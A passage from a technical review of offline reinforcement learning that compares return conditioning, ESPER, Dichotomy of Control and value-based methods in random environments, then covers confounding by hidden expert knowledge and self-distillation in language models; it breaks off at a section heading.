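Yang and colleagues tested random transitions in FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side. For each value of p, they collected 100 trajectories from a trained agent, replacing 30%, 50% or 70% of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer, the variational method and DoC performed similarly. At 50%, DoC did best for every value of p. At 70%, DoC still learned a reasonable policy, while the other two did little better than imitating the whole log.

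This pattern makes sense because copying the successes from a log of mostly good play means copying good play, regardless of any slips on the ice. A larger share of the successes comes from lucky slips when most of the log is random play.

The remaining tests used simulated robots. Yang and colleagues added noise to the actions in four tasks before the simulator carried them out, and in a maze task they added occasional noise to the rewards. Both DoC and the variational method generally did better than the Decision Transformer, and DoC's advantage was clearest in harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. The variational method failed on a simple reaching task when β was badly chosen.

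The tuning favoured the variational method, which used the best of three values of β, while DoC used 1.0 throughout. The Decision Transformer, however, had one fixed target return in each task, such as 6,000 for the running robot. As the long-shot example shows, lowering the target can sometimes make return conditioning work, so part of DoC's advantage on the robots may come from choosing its latent value automatically. Yang and colleagues did not include ESPER or CQL in these experiments.

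### Choosing between ESPER and DoC

Without a direct experimental comparison, the choice depends on how the methods work.

**Random rewards.** In the two-armed bandit, the episode ends when the reward arrives, so there is no next state for ESPER's dynamics model to predict. ESPER would therefore not penalise a cluster containing only lucky pulls of the bad arm, and that cluster's label would be 1. ESPER may still find the right clusters, because separating lucky pulls from unlucky ones doesn't help the action predictor, but the theory no longer guarantees it. Adding the latest reward to the state fixes this, because the dynamics model must then predict that reward. DoC already includes rewards, so it doesn't need this change.

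ESPER gives the policy a cluster's average return, not the cluster itself, so the policy can't distinguish behaviours with the same average. If one group of drivers passes an obstacle on the left, another passes on the right and both average 10, a policy given a target of 10 learns a mixture of the two. Yang and colleagues count this as a defect. The mixture doesn't reduce an ideal policy's average return, because combining two environment-independent groups gives another environment-independent group. But a network that outputs a single action, such as one steering angle, can average left and right and steer straight into the obstacle. DoC avoids this by giving the policy the latent variable, which can be different for the two manoeuvres.

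**Policies without memory.** Paster and colleagues originally stated their theorem for policies that see only the current state, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, in a deterministic environment. The log contains the sequences 00, 11, 01 and 10 equally often. One cluster holds 00 and 11, and the other holds 01 and 10. Both clusters are environment-independent because the environment is deterministic. In the first cluster, each choice is 0 half the time. A policy conditioned on this cluster that cannot remember its first choice therefore produces 01 or 10 in half its episodes, although the cluster contains neither sequence.

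The theorem holds if the policy receives the full history as input, since it can then match its second choice to its first. Yang and colleagues also prove that a policy without memory still gets the right average return, as long as rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. If the reward were 1 for two matching choices, it would depend on the past, and the policy in the counterexample would average 0.5 instead of the 1 predicted for its cluster. ESPER's main experiments used a transformer that takes the history as input, so the error in the theorem does not undermine them.

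ESPER trains its clusters against its dynamics model, and Paster and colleagues warn that such adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Different runs can also settle on different clusters. DoC has a similar weakness because its encoder is trained to lower a score that f is trained to raise. DoC used the same β for every task, which is some evidence that it needs less tuning, but the tasks were fairly small.

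Both methods depend on a network that can detect information about chance. ESPER's network has to predict the next state, while DoC's only has to recognise it among alternatives, which may be easier when states are images or have many dimensions. If the network is too weak, it misses information about chance in the conditioning variable, and the penalty stays as low as if there were none. A sensible check is to train a new, larger dynamics model after the method has finished, once with the conditioning variable as an input and once without. If the variable improves predictions on held-out trajectories, it still contains some information about chance.

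DoC is the better starting point for a task with random rewards or several equally good behaviours. ESPER is easier to inspect, because an engineer can read the trajectories in a cluster and see what they have in common. ESPER also suits a user who wants to ask for a particular level of performance.

### The best group in the log is the limit

Consistency also limits both methods. The policy's average return equals that of some group of logged trajectories, so it cannot exceed the best group's average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DoC falls short at stitching. In the junction example, every trajectory that starts at A and reaches the junction takes the bad action there, so every group that starts at A averages 0, and no latent value leads to the reward.

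Liu and colleagues have extended their stitching method to stochastic environments. The method conditions the policy on the best return still available from the current state. When chance affects returns, they train a network to estimate that return instead of reading it directly from the log. Their guarantee holds only if the estimate is accurate and small errors in it have little effect on the policy.

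They suggest expectile regression as one way to make the estimate. It minimises squared error but gives more weight to errors in one direction. Applied to raw returns, it can reintroduce the effect of luck. If an estimate that is too low is penalised 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, the best single estimate for the casino's 1,000 visitors is about $542. The ten winners pull it far above the average value of either the voucher or the wager.

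### When the environment is hard to model or changes

Driving is difficult for ESPER and DoC because other road users are hard to predict and partly hidden. Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* that both methods work only where a model can learn the transitions well. Their alternative, UNREST, predicts returns instead of states. One network predicts the remaining return before the latest state arrives, and another predicts it afterwards. If the two predictions differ greatly, chance has just had a large effect, and UNREST marks that step as uncertain.

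In calm stretches, UNREST conditions on the reward collected up to the next uncertain step and the number of steps that takes. A car approaching a junction, for example, has a target only for the approach. In uncertain stretches, UNREST removes the target and imitates the logged drivers. In the CARLA driving simulator, Li and colleagues report driving scores 5.2 points above strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points above them in new ones. The method relies on expert data, because imitation in the uncertain stretches is only as good as the drivers in the log. It also ignores consequences beyond the next uncertain step, which Li and colleagues justify by treating driving as a series of nearly independent tasks.

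ESPER and DoC have a different problem with opponents. They average over an opponent's moves as if a fixed random process produced them, but an opponent can change how it plays. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small game and a log of random play. One action has the higher average return in the log but earns 0 against an opponent who answers it well, while the other guarantees at least 1. Conditioning on average returns favours the first action because the random opponent seldom made the damaging reply.

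They prove that policies of this kind are guaranteed to perform well only against opponents like those in the log. Logs often come from play against weak opponents, and a stronger one can exploit what the policy learned from them. Tang and colleagues propose relabeling each action with the return it would earn if the opponent chose the most damaging reply found in the log and the agent then responded as well as possible. Returns are still averaged over true chance events. The engineer has to decide which parts of the environment are opponents, since treating every random event as an opponent would make the policy refuse a gamble that succeeds 99% of the time.

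Another approach keeps a sequence model but uses it for planning. The method in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) plans in learned units that span several time steps. On simulated robots with added randomness, it outperformed two earlier sequence-model planners on every dataset. In one setting, it was the only method tested that performed about as well as CQL.

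## Estimating the value of actions instead

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control remove luck from the conditioning variable, but the policy can do no better than the best group of trajectories in the log. Estimating the value of each action also removes luck, by averaging over outcomes, and it does not limit the policy to what whole trajectories achieved.

In the earlier example, one action returns 100 one time in a hundred and the other always returns 10. If a log contains 5,000 episodes of each, the risky action returned 100 in about 50 of its episodes. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 learns only from those 50. A value estimate also includes the roughly 4,950 episodes that returned 0, so the risky action's average is about 50 × 100 / 5,000 = 1. The safe action's average is 10, so the learner picks it without anyone having to choose a target return or work out which events were luck.

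### How picking the highest estimate brings luck back

The average is reliable here because the log contains thousands of tries. If the log had only nine tries of the long shot, the estimate would never be close to the true value of 1. All nine tries fail in 91% of such logs, which gives an estimate of 0. In the other 9%, at least one try pays off, so the estimate is at least 100 / 9 = 11.1, which makes the long shot look better than the safe action.

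A 9% risk may be tolerable, but it grows with the number of actions. With 20 long shots tried nine times each, the chance that at least one has an estimate above 10 is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 84%. The learner then usually picks an action worth 1 because it was lucky in the log. With 100 tries of each long shot, an estimate above 10 would take at least 11 wins, and the problem practically disappears.

The highest estimate tends to be too high even when all the actions are equally good. Suppose each of ten actions gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the log has ten tries of each. Every action is worth 0.5, but the highest of the ten averages is 0.74 in a typical log. This does no harm in a single decision, because every choice is equally good. Over many steps, however, bootstrapping adds this overestimate to the estimate for the step before. Ten such decisions in a row are worth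 5, but the learner's estimate is about 7.4. A route with many poorly explored choices can therefore get a higher estimate than a well-explored route that is better.

One partial remedy is to choose the action using one half of the log and estimate its value from the other half. The estimate is then right on average, but the chosen action may still be one that rarely succeeds and happened to do well in the first half.

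### Marking down what the log barely covers

Most offline methods also use pessimism, which lowers an estimate when little data supports it. In one version Rawat describes, the learner subtracts c√(H³/N) from the estimate, where N is the number of tries, H is the number of steps in an episode and c is a constant.

Suppose the safe action has 900 tries and the penalty is 30/√N. The safe action scores 10 − 1 = 9, while a long shot with one win in nine tries scores 11.1 − 10 = 1.1. A long shot needs two wins in nine tries to beat the safe action, so the chance that any of the 20 does so falls from 84% to about 7%. However, the learner also turns down good actions with little data. An action that averaged 18 over nine tries would score 8 and lose to the safe one.

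The theory behind this penalty guarantees that the learned policy will do at most slightly worse than the best policy if the log often contains the actions the best policy would take in the states it would visit. The log doesn't need to cover bad actions well, because the penalty keeps the learner away from them.

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids the maximum in another way. It fits Q by ordinary averaging, then fits V to the Q-values of the logged actions by expectile regression, which gives more weight to the higher values. The order of these steps is important. Expectile regression on the casino's raw returns gave an estimate of $542. If we first average each action's returns, the regression uses only the values $105 and $50, and the estimate is just under $105.

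### A comparison where the best policy is known

Rawat tested both families on a pricing problem with random demand, small enough for dynamic programming to find the best policy exactly. A shop has 30 units of perishable stock and 20 periods in which to sell them. In each period it chooses a price from 1 to 10, demand moves at random among four levels, and each unit left at the end costs $2. The methods learned from a log of 500 episodes, and Rawat repeated the experiment with 20 seeds. The logged prices were sensible, higher when demand was high, with some random variation. A second test used a log in which 90% of the prices were drawn uniformly at random.

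| Method | Sensible log, % of optimum | Mostly random log, % of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| RvS | 97.0 | 86 |
| Plain imitation | 96.8 | 95 or more |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3 | 86 |
| CQL | 92.6 | about 92 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 92.0 | 26 |
| IQL | 91.8 | about 92 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 24.7 | 17–27 |

Fitted Q-iteration is the version without pessimism, and Rawat deliberately left out other common safeguards. It earned about a quarter of the optimum, although the averages it was meant to learn would have led to the best policy. Batch-constrained Q-learning chooses only among actions that are fairly common in the log. In the mostly random log, every price was fairly common, so the constraint excluded nothing and the method failed in the same way.

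In the first column, return conditioning did well in a random environment, but imitation did almost as well without any information about returns. RvS's average return was 0.3 higher than imitation's, which is less than the standard error of either. Rawat writes that the Decision Transformer also beat imitation, but its score in the table is lower. The target return was also moderate, at about 184 when the best policy averages 192, rather than the luckiest return in the log.

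The second column is more informative about the choice between the two families. When the log was poor, the return-conditioned policies lost about ten points, while CQL and IQL lost almost nothing. Luck may be part of the reason, since a high return in a mostly random log depends more on demand and less on pricing. The experiment cannot separate the effect of luck from the difficulty of learning from noisy actions. Imitation did best on this log because the sensible price was still the most common one in each situation.

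### Conditioning on advantage

A learner can also use value estimates to label each logged action, then train a policy conditioned on those labels. The usual label is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

Subtracting V removes the luck that comes from the situation. In Dambreville's coin-flip example, the reward is 2x + d, where the coin sets x and the agent chooses d. If the logged agent chose d at random, V is 2x + 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for d = 1 and −0.5 for d = 0, whichever way the coin landed. A policy that imitates the actions with positive advantage always chooses d = 1 and earns 2 on average. Keeping only the best 10% of samples led to an average of 1.75.

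Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗₀.₆*, applied advantage conditioning to robots at the company Physical Intelligence. Their policy is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Training has three steps, which they can repeat:

1. **Collect and score episodes.** The robot attempts the task, and people record whether it succeeded. Each step costs 1, and failure carries a large extra penalty.
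2. **Fit a value network.** It learns from the returns in the data to predict how many steps remain before success. There is no bootstrapping and no maximum, so overestimates cannot build up from step to step.
3. **Label and train.** The program estimates each action's advantage and marks it positive if it exceeds a threshold. The policy trains on all the data with this mark as an extra input, and at run time the input is always "positive".

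The method's guarantee resembles Russo's. The behaviour policy's average advantage is zero in every state. Any reweighting that favours actions with higher advantages makes the average positive or leaves it at zero, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one. In symbols, the new policy is

π̂(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × p(I | A(s, a))^w,

where p(I | A) is the probability of a positive mark, which must rise with the advantage. The exponent w, usually 1, sets how strongly the policy responds to the mark. As before, the guarantee is relative to the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data.

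The guarantee assumes the true advantage, but the training data supply only an estimate from what happened next:

A ≈ (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(state after 50 steps) − V(current state).

The first V averages over everything that could happen after the window, so luck at that stage does not affect the label, but luck within the window does. If a sheet of cardboard happens to come loose easily, the robot's grip looks better than it was. During pre-training, Amin and colleagues extended the window to the end of the episode, which they describe as a higher-variance estimate.

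The casino example shows what can go wrong with such a long window. The average visitor leaves with $94, so each voucher has an estimated advantage of $11, each winning wager $906 and each losing wager −$94. With a threshold of zero, 800 vouchers and ten winning wagers are marked positive. The policy takes the voucher 99% of the time and averages about $104. If the threshold marks only the top 1%, all the positive examples are winning wagers, and the policy's average falls back to $50. With only one state and one decision, a threshold on this estimate is equivalent to a threshold on the return.

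Moderate thresholds are therefore safer. During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. They reduced this to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow. They also marked every human correction as positive, regardless of its estimated advantage.

They tested the method on physical robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. Cloth, liquids and cardboard vary between attempts, so the results depend partly on chance. The final policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and varied laundry as the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. In a stricter test, it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections,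 it succeeded 97% of the time.

On the T-shirts and shorts task, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions in proportion to their estimated quality, completed far fewer items per hour than advantage conditioning when trained on the same data. All three methods used estimated advantages, and the comparison included no policy conditioned on raw returns. So the experiments show that advantage conditioning works on tasks with real randomness, but they do not measure how much of the gain came from removing luck.

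A threshold also turns small errors in the estimate into wrong labels. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this on two robot tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key. They built their own version of Amin and colleagues' labelling rule and compared its labels with hand-made ones. On the bowls, 98% of the rule's positive labels were right, but it missed 29% of the useful moments. Their alternative, a network trained to output the positive or negative label directly, missed 21%. They also fed the label into the part of the policy that computes movements, instead of adding it to the written instruction.

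With both changes, the robot stacked the bowls in 27 of 30 attempts and hung the key in 17 of 30. With the best earlier method of this kind, it succeeded 17 and 10 times. The difference on the bowls is clear, but the difference on the key could be chance. When Wang and colleagues changed only the labels and kept the written instruction, the robot succeeded 21 and 12 times, so the labels alone produced less than half of the total gain on each task.

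However, their labels don't separate luck from skill any better. The network learns to recognise progress by comparing two moments 50 frames apart, so a bowl that happened to slide into place would count as progress.

### Correcting the return signal

Two other hybrids keep the return as the policy's input. Liu and colleagues, whose method conditions on the best return still available from each state, also propose relabelling the log before training. Working backwards through a trajectory, they replace the label at each step with

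reward + the larger of (best label seen from the next state, this trajectory's own next label).

In the junction example, no trajectory from A earned any reward, so without relabelling the target at A is 0 and the policy goes to the junction only half the time. After one pass of relabelling, a trajectory that went from A to the junction has a label of 1, because another trajectory earned 1 from the junction. The policy then always goes to the junction, takes the good action and succeeds. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes are enough to match the best policy that uses only the log's actions.

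The relabelling rule resembles a value-based update, except that it takes the best result from the next state without averaging over chance. Suppose the casino's visitors return for a second night, each with a fresh $100. Everyone who won $1,000 on the first night gets a label of $2,000, because somebody won on the second night. But a visitor who wagers on both nights has only a 1 in 400 chance of winning twice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in stochastic environments the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily bad, and they leave the problem open.

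They tested the version without relabelling on nine D4RL logs of simulated walking robots. RvS with a fixed rule for setting the target scored a total of at most 524, and their method raised this to 602. The gain over a Decision Transformer was much smaller, from 673 to 688. Adding a learned Q-function brought the total to 765, still below the 808 of an existing method that also uses one. In one of the larger mazes, the Decision Transformer scored 0. Their method's best score there was 3.4 without a Q-function and 50.2 with one. Much of the improvement thus came from estimating values.

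These simulators are deterministic or nearly so, so the scores measure stitching but not the effect of luck. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the actions in a small navigation task. When a tenth of the trajectories reached the goal, the method needed an estimate weighted 95% towards high returns, and when 1% did, it needed 99%. The rarer the good route, the more weight the method must put on exceptional returns, and in a random environment many of those are due to luck.

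In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) start from a different problem. They found that many return-conditioned policies barely respond to the target return. On a simulated running robot, the Decision Transformer behaved much the same whatever return the user requested.

Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a second term to the usual imitation loss. During training, the program raises or lowers the target by a random amount and compares the Q-values of the two actions the policy predicts. If the higher target leads to the action with the lower Q-value, the penalty is the difference between them:

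penalty = |Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)| if the order is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

Here a is the action for the original target and a′ is the action for the changed one. Because Q averages over chance, the penalty discourages gambling. In the casino, the imitation term makes the policy wager when the target is $1,000. The penalty counteracts this because a lower target of $105 leads to the voucher, which has a higher Q-value than the wager. Which action the policy learns depends on the weight the engineer gives the penalty.

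Yang and Zhang prove that as the target grows without limit, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, provided the log covers every action. This removes the effect of luck only if the Q-values are accurate, and picking the maximum again favors actions whose values are overestimated. To limit overestimation, Yang and Zhang train two Q-networks and use the lower estimate when bootstrapping.

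On the nine walking-robot logs, Q-ALIGN DT scored 857 in total, compared with 812 for the next best method and 685 for the Decision Transformer. Over the whole range of targets, its results typically missed the target by 9.0 points, compared with 17.9 for the next best method and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. All the tests used standard walking and maze simulators, so it remains unknown whether the policy stays accurate when chance affects the return.

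### Which to choose

Plain imitation is worth trying first, because it takes little work and may already be close to the optimum, as in the pricing problem. If it falls short, the choice of what to try next depends mostly on how random the task is. In a nearly deterministic task whose log contains complete, good trajectories, raw returns are adequate and simple to train on. They are also reasonable when the log is too small to support value estimates, as with the 25 demonstrations of the simulated hand.

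When chance has a large effect, the choice between cleaned statistics and value estimates depends on what the log contains. Cleaned statistics suit a log made by a few distinct policies, at least one of which is good enough to copy. ESPER or DoC needs many trajectories of each kind of behaviour, but not reliable estimates for every action in every state. Value estimates are better if the good decisions are scattered across otherwise poor trajectories, because they can be used to combine those decisions. The log must then contain each important action often enough to estimate its average outcome reliably, which takes hundreds of tries for an action that succeeds one time in a hundred.

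Long episodes make all three methods harder to use. Raw returns need a complete winning sequence, cleaned statistics need a good group of complete trajectories, and bootstrapped values accumulate errors at every step. Value estimates usually work best, but no offline method is reliable if the log lacks the decisive actions. Rawat cites a proof that in some problems the number of samples an offline learner needs doubles with every added step, while a learner that can experiment needs far fewer.

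Methods that rely on prediction alone are more stable to train. A team that doesn't have the resources to tune a bootstrapped learner can fit a value network to the returns in the log and condition on the advantage, as Amin and colleagues did. Both parts are ordinary supervised learning. The engineer should keep the threshold moderate and check a sample of the positive labels by looking up how the same action turned out elsewhere in the log. If the best-looking action has been tried only a few times, the team can't tell from the log whether it is good or was just lucky, and should try it more often before the policy depends on it.

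## Learning from agents who knew more than the policy

More tries of an action give a reliable average outcome only if they take place under the conditions the policy will face. Even a very long log can fail to meet this requirement, because the people who produced it may have known something the policy cannot see, and their choices may have worked only because of that knowledge.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. In a log of 1,000 games, the expert opens each box about 500 times and wins every time.

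A policy trained on this log has to choose a box without observing where the prize is. It opens each box half the time, as the expert did, and wins half its games. But a model trained on the same log predicts a prize with probability 1 whichever box the policy opens, because no game in the log ended with a frog.

Every game in the log was a success, so conditioning on success changes nothing. The success rate still falls from the expert's 100% to 50% for the policy. Russo's guarantee of improvement does not apply because the expert's choices depended on a fact that the state did not include.

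### Conditioning and intervening

The model's prediction is right for the expert's games but wrong for the policy's, because the first calls for conditioning on the action and the second for intervening on it. Conditioning on an action means looking only at the cases in which it happened. Intervening means setting the action from outside, regardless of what would normally cause it.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing an action and setting it yourself. If a farmer runs the sprinkler mostly in dry months, seeing it on is evidence of a dry month, but switching it on yourself tells you nothing about the month. The usual notation is P(· | a) for conditioning on action a and P(· | do(a)) for intervening to set it.

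In the box game, the prize's location affects which box the expert opens, and the location and the choice together determine the result. The location is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. When the policy chooses, the location no longer affects the choice, but it still affects the result.

Let θ be the prize's location. If the expert opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

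P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

so the probability of a prize is

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

If the policy opened box 1, the location keeps its original probabilities:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The two calculations agree if the policy can see θ, because the action then adds no information about it.

The log cannot show which calculation is right. Suppose a host waited for the player's choice and then put the prize in the chosen box. The log would look the same, but opening either box really would produce a prize, and both probabilities would be 1. Ortega and colleagues therefore stress that calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowledge of the causal structure. (Philosophers draw a similar distinction between evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates, and causal decision theory, which judges it by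 what it brings about. Ortega and colleagues do not rely on either theory.)

The argument also applies to return conditioning, because the user's choice of a target is an intervention too. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe drivers who hear the weather forecast and slow down on icy days, even where the ice is invisible. Suppose the drivers take 30 minutes on 900 clear days and 50 minutes on 100 icy days. A policy with no forecast and a target of 30 minutes drives fast every day. In the log, a 30-minute trip was evidence of a clear road, but a user can set a 30-minute target on an icy day too.

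### Why removing luck is not enough

In the gambling environment, the random outcome was determined after the action, so selecting high returns kept the lucky cases. In the box game, the prize is in place before the action, and the policy fails even without any selection. A statistic that removes the first problem does not necessarily remove the second.

To see both at once, suppose the prize is worth $10 and the frog nothing. A player can also take a sure $7 or buy a lottery ticket that pays $100 one time in a hundred. In a log of 10,000 games, experts open the right box in 4,000, while uninformed players take the $7 in 5,000 and buy a ticket in 1,000.

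| Label on each trajectory | Target | What the policy does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own return | $100 | buys a ticket | $1 |
| Average return of its action in the log | $10 | opens a box at random | $5 |
| Average return of its action when the policy tries it | $7 | takes the sure payment | $7 |

The labels in the second row are environment-independent in the log, because they give no information about the result beyond what the action gives. They remove the effect of the ticket's luck and raise the average from $1 to $5. But the policy still averages only half its target, and it would do better to take the $7. Estimating values from the log leads to the same mistake, because each box's estimate is $10.

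The theorems behind ESPER and Dichotomy of Control assume that the environment will respond to the policy's actions as it did in the log. That assumption fails here because the expert always opens the box with the prize, while the policy finds it only half the time. The values in the third row are corrected by having the policy try each action itself. To average $10, the policy would still need to know where the prize is before choosing, and relabelling returns can't provide that information.

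### How a first guess can decide a whole episode

Over many steps, the policy's own actions can mislead it. Many policies, including the Decision Transformer, take their past actions as input. In the training data, the expert chose those actions, so they were evidence of what the expert knew, but at run time the policy chooses them, and they are not evidence of anything hidden. If the policy still treats them as evidence, it can make errors that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

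They demonstrate it with a bandit that has five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. A policy without this knowledge starts with a random arm. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best was 20% before the pull, and the two ways of updating it give

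- **conditioning on the pull:** 0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33
- **treating the pull as an intervention:** 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08

With conditioning, arm 3 looks better after failing than before, because the pull multiplies its odds against any other arm by six and the failure divides them by only three. A policy that updates this way tends to pull the same arm again, which raises the odds further.

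In Ortega and colleagues' 20-round sample runs, the policy that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. The policy that treated its actions as interventions tried several arms first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

Language models can make the same mistake with their own words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the name makes further statements about Maxwell more probable, and the model builds on its guess.

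### What a longer history can reveal

Giving the policy more context can help, because hidden facts often have effects it can observe. A car without a weather forecast can still detect its wheels slipping. Ortega and colleagues note that when observations are rich enough to identify the situation, conditioning and intervening give nearly the same answer. If the best arm in the bandit paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, each failure would divide an arm's odds of being the best by 19. This would outweigh the factor of six from the pull, so the policy would soon stop pulling a bad arm.

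Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a similar bandit in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using many combinations of noise in the feedback and in the expert's choices. After 2,000 rounds, plain imitation with the full history matched the expert in some settings. In others it kept pulling its first arm, which was right one time in five. A slight change in the noise could turn success into failure. A policy that used only the feedback as evidence, not its own choices, matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

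Giving the learner past steps also made plain imitation worse on simulated robots. In one task, the expert could see a target speed, while the learner could see only whether it was above or below that speed. Plain imitation performed worse with the last five steps as input than with the current step alone. Adding the earlier steps caused no such sharp decline for a method that learned from the expert's corrections to the learner's own attempts.

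Swamy and colleagues' guarantees depend on two conditions. First, the hidden fact must leave some trace before the policy has to decide. The box game fails this condition because the policy has to choose on its first move. Second, the policy must be able to recover from what it does before it has worked out the hidden fact. A bandit policy can pull another arm after a bad one, but a driving policy can't recover once the car has skidded off an icy road.

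Adding the wrong input can be harmful too. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a robot in a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also influences how the expert turns, so a policy given the compass reading learns to turn when it changes. When the wind follows a different pattern, the policy steers into walls.

Tagor and colleagues use a causal diagram, which records which variables affect which, to decide what the policy may take as input. In simulated tasks with hidden causes, their methods reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while imitation methods that ignored the causal structure failed. But the engineer has to know the diagram, and the method assumes that influences last for a limited time.

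### Training a policy to treat its actions as interventions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure that prevents self-delusion. The policy acts, and its own action goes into the history. An expert who can see the hidden fact then says what they would have done at that point, and training makes the policy more likely to choose the expert's action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the policy learns from an action that nobody carried out. They train predictions of observations on what happened, which they call factual teaching.

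During this training, the policy chooses the actions in the history without access to the hidden fact. The actions themselves therefore add no evidence about that fact, and the network learns to rely on their results.

The procedure needs an expert who can respond to whatever the policy does, and recorded demonstrations cannot do this. Suppose the policy pulls arm 3 at a point where the recorded expert pulled arm 1. The recording does not show what would have happened next. A larger log does not solve this problem, because even if another recording begins with arm 3, it may come from a game with a different best arm.

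Vuorio and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require questioning an expert. The policy first explores the environment, and a network uses this experience to learn to infer the hidden fact from the results of actions. The network then estimates the hidden fact in each of the expert's recordings, and the policy learns to act on such estimates. They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays the same throughout each one, and every action is taken infinitely often in every state.

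Another option is to retrain the policy on its own trajectories. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and five changed, but the experts in the training data always knew the whole code. A model trained on their games wrongly predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. After retraining on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, its prediction error (KL divergence) fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining did not reveal the five changing positions.

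Retraining can therefore correct a policy's predictions, which sometimes leads to better actions. In the game with four options, the retrained policy would predict an average of $5 from the boxes it opens and could switch to the sure $7, though it still could not earn the expert's $10.

Retraining works better when the policy has all the information it needs and only the log's later decisions were poor. In another game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who starts with a diamond wins only by choosing diamonds all three times, while a player who starts with a heart wins half the time. If the log contains random play, a policy conditioned on winning starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always win after doing so. Repeatedly retraining the policy on the games it wins raises that share to a half, then two thirds,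 and eventually close to 1.

### Language models that learn from a teacher with the answer

On-policy self-distillation uses one language model as both student and teacher, and deliberately gives the teacher more information. The student sees a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also sees a worked solution, and gives its probabilities for each next word of the student's attempt. The student then trains to match those probabilities.

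Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best possible student averages the teacher's probabilities over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The remaining loss is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next word and the hidden solution. In the box game, the best student therefore opens each box half the time and has a remaining loss of log 2, or 0.69, which training cannot reduce.

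*PAST* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The task is to write a string of identical bits. The student picks each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's attempt and answers with that bit at every position, so it would always succeed on its own. The student can't see that bit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's advice averages out to what the student already does. Imitating the teacher's own finished strings would have worked, because a random first bit followed by copies of it always passes.

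Hossain and colleagues measured how much seeing the solution helped a small model on mathematics problems. They cut off the model's failed attempts partway and had it finish them. It reached the right answer 77% of the time when it could see the solution and 37% of the time when it couldn't. For attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The researchers therefore trained the student only along attempts with a correct final answer.

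The new method raised average scores on competition problems by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes, while the gain from ordinary self-distillation fell from 3.05 points in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest. Missing information probably does not explain all of that drop, since the gap on failed attempts had already narrowed to 67% versus 50% in the middle-sized model. The new method also has to generate more attempts.

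An attempt that reaches the correct answer can still be a poor example in some respects. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains that a teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating, so the student learns to skip a stage of reasoning that it needs. The review cites relative performance losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length before answering. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that suppressing expressions of uncertainty too much can harm reasoning even when the training attempts are correct.

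### What a predictor infers from a good outcome

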